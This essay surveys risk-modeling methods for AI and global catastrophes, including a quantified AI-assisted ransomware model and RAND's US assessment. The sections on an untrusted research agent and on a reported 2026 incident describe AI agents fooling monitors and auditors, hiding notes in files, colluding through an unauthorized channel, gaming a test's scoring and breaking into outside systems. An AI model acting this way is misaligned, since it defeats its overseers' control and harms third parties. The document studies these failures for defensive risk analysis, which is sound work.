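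*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, treats the study of catastrophic AI risks as a separate tradition that began in philosophical and technical writing. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, instead reviewed ten techniques from older industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. They wrote that these techniques would "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, but that companies should not skip the easy step of looking at them.

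Analysts have since tried PRA, STPA and numerical models of misuse. No published study appears to apply HHM or Haimes's other methods to advanced AI, although some of the work follows a similar procedure under other names.

### Probabilities without components

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the usual form of PRA doesn't fit modern AI systems. An engineer can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but an AI system doesn't divide into parts like these. Its decision-making is opaque and changes with each round of training, and it may fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

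In this version of PRA, assessors look for hazards under each of the system's "aspects", such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the actions its surroundings allow. This is much like filling in the boxes of an HHM. They then trace paths between these aspects and harm in society, working both forwards and backwards. Finally, they assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions.

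Each probability band can cover a factor of ten. This avoids a fault in the Virginia road study's matrix, which put one chance in a hundred and one in a million in the same column. But uncertainty grows with each step along a path, as it does in estimates of laboratory escapes. If the probabilities of four steps are each uncertain by a factor of ten, their product is uncertain by a factor of up to 10,000, or closer to 100 if the errors are independent and partly cancel.

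*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps similar paths without quantifying them. It lists a hazard, an event and a consequence for an example of each risk. This is enough to start discussing safeguards, but not to decide how much to spend on them.

### From a ransomware gang to a dollar figure

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did estimate risks numerically. Their team, led from the research organization SaferAI, built nine models of cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method and then shortening the list, a process that resembles HHM followed by RFRM. They favoured kinds of attack that had happened before and dropped those that seemed unrealistic, that AI would hardly help, or that duplicated others.

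These filters keep scenarios that have data, but they tend to remove attacks that nobody has tried, which may be where AI matters most. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. If amateur hackers never attack uranium plants today, the current number of attacks is zero, and multiplying zero by any factor cannot give an estimate of how many attacks AI would add.

One of their models concerns gangs of about ten criminals who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs get in through a flaw in software connected to the internet, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The model starts with the losses such gangs would cause without AI.

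| Input | 5% value | Most likely | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Ransom, averaged over all victims | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

Murray and colleagues base their estimate of the number of gangs on industry reports. They assume that about 200 gangs of this size exist, that 40% of them attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. This gives 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.29, or about nine, which they round to ten.

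An attack has nine steps that can fail. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and estimated the chance of success at each from published data and judgement. The gang has a 60% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of running its own code, a 70% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, and so on. The chance that all nine succeed is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 ≈ 0.064

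and the expected loss is

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

As a check, they calculated that if every ransomware criminal earned as much as these gang members, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The data firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The figures are reassuringly close, but the check covers only ransoms, and recovery costs make up about four-fifths of the loss per attack.

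The nine chances can be multiplied only if each already allows for success at the earlier steps. As in the bioterrorism event tree, averages mislead when one factor affects several steps, as the strength of a company's defences does here. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time at half of all companies and 50% of the time at the rest. About 19% of attacks then succeed, but multiplying nine average chances of 70% gives only 4%. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. An expert who forgets to do so and thinks of an average company at every step will give too low a figure.

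### How a test score becomes a probability

To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each task, they asked experts what value an input to the model would take if criminals had an AI system that could do that task and all the easier ones.

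No formula turns a score into a probability, so an expert who knows what the AI system can do has to judge what criminals could do with it. Some of these judgements have little to do with the test. For example, Murray and colleagues link ransom size to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

Nine of the 43 security experts invited to make the estimates for the ransomware model accepted. Each had to give 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. One expert's value for AI-assisted crime was only a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

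For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues replaced the experts with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five specialists with different backgrounds. They also ran it on the ransomware scenario, so its estimates can be compared with the human ones. On average, its probability estimates were within 6% of the experts'. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total loss were far higher than the model's, in some cases over ten times as high.

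The simulated experts put the gang's most likely chance of getting in at 66% with the best AI of October 2025, and at 77% with AI that could do every task in the benchmarks. Drawing 100,000 random samples from all the estimates gave the following results for the annual loss.

| AI available to criminals | 5% value | Most likely | 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
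| Able to do every task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million isn't comparable to the nearly identical figure without AI, because the earlier figure came from multiplying the most likely values without random draws.

In two of the nine scenarios, the model shows AI reducing the average loss. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might hinder some attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. For quantities, they calculate the average as

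(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose that without AI the most likely number of gangs is 10, with a range of 0 to 100. The average is then 23. If a simulated expert estimates that with AI the most likely number is still 10 but the range is only 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The estimated loss would drop by more than half even though the expert thought AI would not change the most likely number.

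A more direct approach is to run trials that measure "uplift", or how much better people do a task with AI than without it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports such trials at the developer Anthropic, which scored written plans for biological work. Scores were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is so small that it could be due to chance, and neither figure measures the probability of an attack. Outsiders also cannot repeat the trials.

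Trials are also slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that a large one can take months, while new models appear weekly. It proposes training a statistical model to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and keeping human trials for spot checks and cases where the predicted uplift passes a threshold. This would save time, but it would stop working once models could complete every benchmark task, because their scores would no longer differ.

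### The input that matters most

The range for the best AI of October 2025 runs from $8.8 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200. The published percentiles show roughly where this uncertainty comes from. When independent quantities multiply, the squares of their ranges add, if one measures the ranges in logarithms:

√(3.54² + 2.74² + 2.12² + 1.89²) ≈ 5.30

and e^5.30 is about 200, which agrees with the simulation. The table gives each input's part in the sum.

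| Input | 95% value ÷ 5% value | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 34 | 45% |
| Number of gangs | 16 | 27% |
| Attempts per gang | 8 | 16% |
| Recovery cost | 7 | 13% |

Of the four inputs, the chance of success adds the most uncertainty. The least certain of its nine steps is running the gang's own code on the victim's machines, whose probability ranges from 10% to 92%. Even if researchers knew the chance of success exactly, the other three inputs would still leave a range of about a factor of 50. Murray and colleagues used a different measure of uncertainty on all nine models and found that the four inputs contributed about equally.

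### An agent its owners don't trust

There is much less data on AI systems escaping their operators' control than on familiar dangers that AI may increase, such as ransomware gangs, so researchers have turned to STPA to study loss of control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a company whose AI agent does research on the company's secret code. The company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, so it uses safeguards meant to work even if the agent tries to cause harm.

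A weaker but more trusted model and a second copy of the agent both check the agent's work. Suspicious work goes to a human auditor, and a staff team can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses and 18 hazards, and focused on the hazard that the agent sends sensitive data out of the company. He checked each command for the four ways it can be unsafe under STPA, then looked for causes. These are four of his results.

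| Command | Danger | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the agent | Staff wait too long after an attempted theft | Pressure to finish the research |
| Erase the agent's memory | Some of the memory survives | A software bug, and no check that the erasure worked |
| Send suspicious work to the auditor | The auditor approves malicious code | The agent has persuaded the auditor |
| Fetch a file | The agent leaves itself notes in files it can edit | Reviewers don't look for patterns of small changes |

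In Haimes's terms, the files in the last row are a state that the agent's sessions share. An analyst who lists only the agent's official memory will wrongly conclude that each session starts from scratch. The stored touchdown signal on Mars Polar Lander was a similar hidden state, but the lander's software, unlike the agent, did not look for places to store data.

Using a copy of the agent as its monitor creates a risk of common-cause failure. The same flaw in training could lead the agent to steal and the copy to approve the theft, so the monitor would not prevent it.

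Mylius started from an outline of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. He used STPA and found causes missing from the outline, but its writers had not meant it to be complete. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He also cites a trial at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major service incidents. That is a good result for so little work, although the incidents had already happened.

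A company might also lose control gradually. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) argues that event trees need a clear first event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. It pairs STPA with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which analysts use to look for danger in the ordinary variation of people's work. For example, if busy staff check 5% less of an agent's work each month than the month before, after two years they will check only 29% of what they once did, even though nothing has broken and no single month looks alarming.

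Mylius suggests that language models could do part of the analysis, which would make it cheaper. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such a tool. The hazards it found include an analysis that mixes results from different versions of a model, a report released with known errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the result. An AI system that analyses a similar system could also miss a flaw they share.

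### Tests that the agents escaped

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found in its own investigation, published in August, that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel. About 700 of them joined the attack.

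Three assumptions failed. The first was that the test environment would keep the agents away from outside systems. The second was that the agents would work separately, but they worked together. The third was that a test measures a system without changing what it does. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, so the test helped cause the accident.

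The loss of independence also weakens the evidence from a test in which nothing goes wrong. If 1,200 separate agents complete a test without trying to escape, the rule of three gives an upper limit of one in 400 on each agent's chance of trying. If the agents can communicate and act as a group, the same result may count as only one trial, in which case the upper limit rises to 95%.

Anthropic has had accidents like OpenAI's. The Anadolu Agency reported on 31 July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. An analyst who judged at the start of 2026 that isolation was very unlikely to fail would have been badly wrong.

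An earlier analysis could have listed some of this. The hazards in Mylius's 2025 analysis already include an agent that creates unauthorized communication channels, and his unsafe commands include a shutdown that comes too late. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. STPA looks for faults of this kind, where a warning is missing or slow.

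Other parts of the accident are obvious only in hindsight. Mylius considered one agent and the copy that monitored it, rather than a large group of agents. In his scenario, the agent was working inside the company rather than being tested. All six losses he listed were the company's, although he notes that a full analysis could include other people's. As at Three Mile Island, the general type of failure had been listed before the accident, but the particular sequence of events had not.

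The nuclear industry has a second method for such cases, called deterministic analysis. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that the industry combines PRA with this method, which uses cautious design rules instead of probabilities. Engineers assume that a given accident has begun and show that the plant can withstand it. The safeguards in Mylius's scenario follow the same principle, since they are designed on the assumption that the agent is hostile. A developer who works this way does not need to estimate how often agents will try to escape, but still has to show that the safeguards would hold against agents that work together.

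### What weak numbers are good for

Murray and colleagues do not recommend using their exact figures for decisions. They argue that publishing figures lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which is not possible with words like "high risk". *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) adds that building a model is useful in itself because it can reveal a step that holds attackers back and that AI might make easier.

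The ransomware model supports part of this defence because its comparisons are more reliable than its totals, as with the model of accidental nuclear war. If better backups halve the chance that encrypting a company's files does serious harm, the expected loss also halves regardless of the number of gangs, at least until the gangs adapt.

The proportion is less useful for setting a budget. For the best AI of October 2025, half of the loss ranges from $4.4 million to about $870 million a year, so backups that cost $50 million a year could cost far more than they save or far less. The model also can't be used to identify the best step to defend, because halving the chance of success at any of the nine steps has the same effect. The choice depends on what each defence costs, which the model does not include.

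Multiplying probability by severity causes problems for the worst outcomes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that if a system had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The product would then be infinite for any probability above zero, so a safeguard that cut the probability of catastrophe by 99% would seem worthless. As with Weitzman's theorem, the infinity comes from how the analyst values the loss. Developers can avoid it by comparing the probabilities of catastrophe directly, if they have some evidence for them.

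### What the rules require

Several rules now oblige or encourage developers to do this kind of analysis. The most specific is the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most capable models should write scenarios for each serious risk, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They can express the estimate as a probability distribution, but a score or a risk matrix is also acceptable.

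California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish their methods for assessing catastrophic risks, including incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Some developers also publish their risk assessments, and Anthropic's safety policy has included regular risk reports since February 2026.

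The choice of method remains unsettled. Mylius found in 2025 that developers' safety policies mentioned workshops and discussions with experts, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* noted in June 2026 that no established standard existed for managing the risks of general-purpose AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers may have to rely on expert judgement where records are sparse, but that researchers have hardly studied how to use it properly for advanced AI.

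Two developers could therefore assess similar models, one with a matrix and the other with a range of annual losses, and outsiders could not tell which model was more dangerous. It would help if developers used a shared set of scenarios and were required to state the highest and lowest probability they consider plausible for each one. Regulators could then at least see whether two companies disagreed about the danger or had only described it differently.

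## Failures that reach the whole world

Haimes's methods assume that the system has a boundary, that help can come from outside it, that somebody has authority over the options, and that people survive to learn from a failure. None of these assumptions is fully true when the system is the whole world. By contrast, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders could investigate and the rest of the economy carried on.

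### No outside and no reserves

Analysts who use HHM or event trees usually take the frequency of outside events as given. This is reasonable for asteroids and hurricanes. Neglecting a hospital's generators, for example, doesn't make a hurricane more likely to strike it. But people create many of the hazards that could do worldwide damage, and the chance that one of these causes a disaster depends on the condition of the world.

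Suppose crops fail badly in one year out of ten, and the chance of a large war is 0.5% in an ordinary year and 5% in a year of crop failure. The chance of war then averages 0.95% a year. An analyst who treated war and crop failure as independent outside events would put the chance of both in one year at 0.1 × 0.95%, or about 0.1%. The correct figure is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%.

A boundary also lets analysts divide the work. The Virginia road team could leave most of the effects of a blackout to people who study power supplies, but analysts studying the whole world have no neighbouring study to pass a problem to.

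The dynamic IIM's resilience coefficients come from past recoveries, which were faster because other regions sent crews and spare parts, so the model's recovery times implicitly include outside help. Suppose that outsiders did three-quarters of the repairs for the industry that recovers in 60 days, and that recovery speed is proportional to the work done each day. Without them, the industry would need about 247 days to recover and lose about 54 days' output instead of 13. Trade is also a form of outside help that a global disaster can remove. In the Dutch model, factories in other provinces replaced some of South Holland's lost production, but if harvests fail everywhere, no region has a surplus to sell.

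### No owner and no second attempt

Phase II of RFRM keeps the scenarios that concern one decision-maker, and the surrogate worth trade-off method relies on officials to judge how much further safety is worth, but nobody holds such a position for the whole world. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there’s a problem* argues that no government is even making a systematic effort to understand these risks. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and prevents $60 billion of expected losses, spread evenly over 20 countries. Each country gains only $3 billion, so none will pay for the measure alone.

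Relatively few states and companies control certain hazards. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) notes that nine states have nuclear weapons, and that 78 corporate and state producers of fossil fuels account for more than 70% of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions. Each could apply RFRM to its own decisions, but if it filtered risks by its own interests, it would tend to leave harm to everyone else out of the analysis.

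The last phase of RFRM uses experience to improve the analysis. Rocket makers had 390 lost vehicles to learn from by 1999. At one worldwide catastrophe a century, it would take 39,000 years to collect as many cases. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would still leave more than seven billion people who could learn from it, so only extinction would make learning impossible. But survivors might be unable to use what they learned. Arnscheidt and colleagues point out that a collapsed society might struggle to industrialise again, because people have already used most of the easily reached coal and oil. Smaller disasters, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, also teach lessons, but those lessons could be misleading if the world has a threshold like the one in the model of two dependent networks.

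### How the global system creates risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues offer a framework that does not require anything outside the system being analysed. Their "global system" is the worldwide web of economic, social, political and cultural relations, together with the materials people extract from the Earth. As a rough guide, they call a catastrophe global if it kills at least 10% of humanity. That is about 800 million people, or 80 times the 10 million pandemic deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic would count as a global catastrophe.

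The framework has four parts. A hazard is the event or process that sets off the harm. Vulnerability is the property of the system that determines how much harm a given hazard does. Amplification is the process by which the harm grows beyond the direct damage. Latent risk is dormant today but would become active if the system changed.

Nuclear war involves all four. The hazard comes from within the system, because building weapons seems rational to each government given what the others do. A war could cool the climate and cause crops to fail. Governments often respond to food shortages by restricting exports, which amplifies the damage because it usually raises prices further. The world is vulnerable because it relies on a few staple grains, a few exporting countries, and industrial fertiliser and machinery. The shortage of accessible coal and oil is a latent risk, since it would matter only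 after a collapse.

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, according to Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a report by the research organization RAND. If a war killed 300 million people directly and two billion indirectly, civil defence that halved the direct deaths would save 150 million people, while food reserves that halved the indirect deaths would save a billion.

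Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018) analysed catastrophic risks in terms of hazard, vulnerability and exposure, where exposure means how much of the population or system a hazard reaches. If a war causes a famine that reaches half of the world's eight billion people and kills a fifth of those it reaches, 800 million die. Halving either share would save 400 million lives without making the war less likely.

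Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute growing vulnerability to three trends: closer connections between countries, less diversity, and dependence on complex technology. They illustrate the effect of connections with a thought experiment about 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Suppose a gust of wind has a 10% chance of knocking over each untied ladder, independently of the others. A bundle of tied ladders falls if the gust would have knocked over at least a fifth of them had they been untied.

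| Arrangement | Average number lost per gust | Chance that all 100 fall |
|---|---|---|
| Untied | 10 | Practically zero |
| Two bundles of 50 | 2.5 | 1 in 1,700 |
| One bundle of 100 | 0.2 | 1 in 500 |

Tying all the ladders together cuts the average loss by a factor of 50 but creates a real chance of losing them all. Haimes's f4 shows this risk only if the analyst sets the cut-off far enough into the tail. With the rope, the average loss in the worst tenth of gusts falls from about 15 ladders to two, but in the worst one in 500 it rises from about 21 ladders to all 100.

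The physicist Dirk Helbing applied this kind of reasoning to global networks in 2013, using the term "hyper-risks" for the danger that they turn small disruptions into very large ones. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of the *Ever Given*, a container ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021. The blockage cost billions of dollars in lost trade. It shows that one ship can disrupt trade across continents, but it is weaker evidence that the world is close to collapse, because trade recovered.

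### Mechanisms without predictions

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the global system as a ball in a valley. A strong enough hazard pushes the ball over a ridge and into a worse valley. This picture fits any outcome, because nobody can measure the valley's depth beforehand, so a recovery can always be explained by a deep valley and a collapse by a shallow one. Perrow's critics made a similar complaint about his idea of complexity. Officials also can't use a list of mechanisms to work out how likely a collapse is or which measure would prevent the most harm.

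Arnscheidt and colleagues concede part of this, describing the picture as vastly oversimplified and writing that their framework is not a complete causal model. In their view, the value of a conceptual framework depends largely on its goals and how well it achieves them. This standard is fair, but meeting it requires evidence that the framework leads people to dangers or remedies they would miss by studying one hazard at a time. Food reserves may be an example, since someone studying only missiles could easily overlook them.

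Researchers could also test some of the claims on a smaller scale. If connections absorb small shocks and spread large ones, countries that trade a lot of grain should have steadier prices than others after a local crop failure, but less steady prices when harvests fail in several major exporting countries at once. Price records would allow at least a rough check. Failing to find this pattern would count against the theory, though finding it would not prove that the whole world could collapse in the same way.

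### An assessment for the US government

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act (text on GovInfo) requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. It also requires estimates for each threat "where reasonably feasible and credible". Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes the act's definition of a global catastrophic risk, which refers to events that would significantly harm or set back human civilization. Unlike the 10% guideline, this definition doesn't specify a number of deaths.

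RAND published the assessment at the end of October 2024. The middle column of the table gives the likelihoods from the assessment's summary. The last column converts them to likelihoods over 30 years, assuming a constant rate.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 metres wide, which could destroy a city | Once in 100 years | 26% |
| Asteroid about 300 metres wide, which could devastate a country | Once in 100,000 years | 0.03% |
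| Asteroid about 3 kilometres wide, with worldwide damage | Once in 10 million years | 0.0003% |
| Volcanic supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | 0.2% |
| Nuclear war | Negligible to more than 80% this century | Negligible to more than 38% |
| Warming of more than 4 °C | Less than 1% | No yearly rate |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | No figure |
| AI | No figure ("deeply uncertain") | No figure |

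Willis and colleagues describe consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to society and loss of human capability. They sort death tolls into four ranges, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more", and rate the other three categories by intensity, extent and duration. A disaster that killed relatively few people but destroyed orderly government could therefore still count as a catastrophe.

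They give two reasons for not relying on probabilities. First, the evidence is sparse because some hazards are new, extremely rare, or poorly understood. They doubt that even structured surveys of experts would help much with the newest ones. Second, the hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead describe how each disaster could unfold, which parts of the sequence people understand, and where somebody could intervene.

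The first reason is strong for AI, but it supports giving a wide range at least as well as it supports giving no figure. Any single total of the kind Congress requested would mostly reflect its compilers' opinions about war, AI and pandemics. The natural hazards with worldwide effects add up to about 0.2% over 30 years, while estimates for nuclear war alone run from almost nothing to more than 38%.

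A bigger weakness is that the assessment concentrates on each hazard's direct effects. Willis and colleagues say that indirect effects also deserve consideration, and that interactions among hazards are one factor that could change the risk. If famine would cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war, a study of direct effects leaves out most of the harm.

The law also requires a plan for keeping civilians alive. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments can do little, and that the military cannot help much. Planning without outside help is right for a worldwide disaster. The head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must lead an exercise within a year of the plan's completion, and a report to Congress is due within another year. No public account of the plan or the exercise appears to exist. The law gives the Secretary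 no new powers except to coordinate the assessments and reports.

In May 2026 a council appointed by President Trump recommended giving states more responsibility for disasters and raising the damage threshold for federal aid by more than 50%, as WSKG's *A Trump council recommends overhauling FEMA. Here are 3 key changes* (2026) reports. A worldwide catastrophe would exceed any threshold, so the change would matter mainly for how states prepare. A supporter told WSKG that it would encourage states to do more for themselves, but many state officials warn that they lack the money and staff. Whether or not states prepare more, the plan required by the 2022 law has to work without them.

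### Preparing without a probability

If a war, a volcanic eruption or an asteroid halved the world's harvests for two years, a reserve holding one year's supply of food would make up the shortfall. Officials would not have to decide which disaster was most likely, because the reserve's value depends on their combined probability.

They would still need a rough idea of that combined figure. Suppose that the reserve costs $50 billion a year and would save 500 million lives in such a famine, and that governments will pay $1 million to save a life. The reserve is then worth buying if the chance of the famine is above

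$50 billion ÷ (500 million × $1 million) = 1 in 10,000 a year

If every supereruption would cause such a famine, eruptions contribute a chance of one in 15,000 a year. To justify buying the reserve, nuclear war would need to add only one in 30,000 a year, or about 0.3% over a century. An official who could not say whether the chance of such a war was 1% or 80% could still easily decide to buy the reserve, because both figures are above 0.3%.

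Decoupling, or reducing the connections between regions, is harder to justify in this way because it has drawbacks in ordinary years. Splitting the 100 ladders into two bundles cuts the chance of losing them all by about 70%, but it multiplies the average loss by 12. A country that grew more of its own grain might pay higher prices every year for protection it seldom needed. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend providing backups for vital infrastructure, dividing it carefully into modules, and keeping a variety of ways to respond to disruption. They accept that connections and specialisation have brought large benefits, so somebody has to decide how much of those benefits to give up.

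General preparations also do not cover every risk. Willis and colleagues list food stockpiles and plans to keep government running as responses to nuclear war. For AI, they mark response and recovery as "not applicable" because they consider it too uncertain what a disaster would look like.

Some measures create new risks, which are difficult to weigh without probabilities. For example, spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could limit climate change by cooling the planet, but if the spraying suddenly stopped, the planet would warm very quickly. Arnscheidt and colleagues use this as an example of latent risk, and Haimes's sixth question is meant to uncover such effects. Suppose that spraying would save 100 million lives over a century of peace, but that a war would stop it and the sudden warming would kill a billion more people. Ignoring any lives saved before the war, the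 programme does more good than harm only if the chance of war is below one in 11, or about 9%. Published estimates for nuclear war range from far below that figure to far above it, so whether the programme seems worthwhile depends on which estimate is used.

Ranking hazards by probability is most useful where the evidence is good. A supereruption is about 670 times as likely as the impact of an asteroid 3 kilometres wide, which is a strong reason to worry more about eruptions if the two would do similar harm. But governments might do more good by spending the next dollar on asteroids, because Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, whereas they list several experimental methods of deflecting or breaking up an asteroid.
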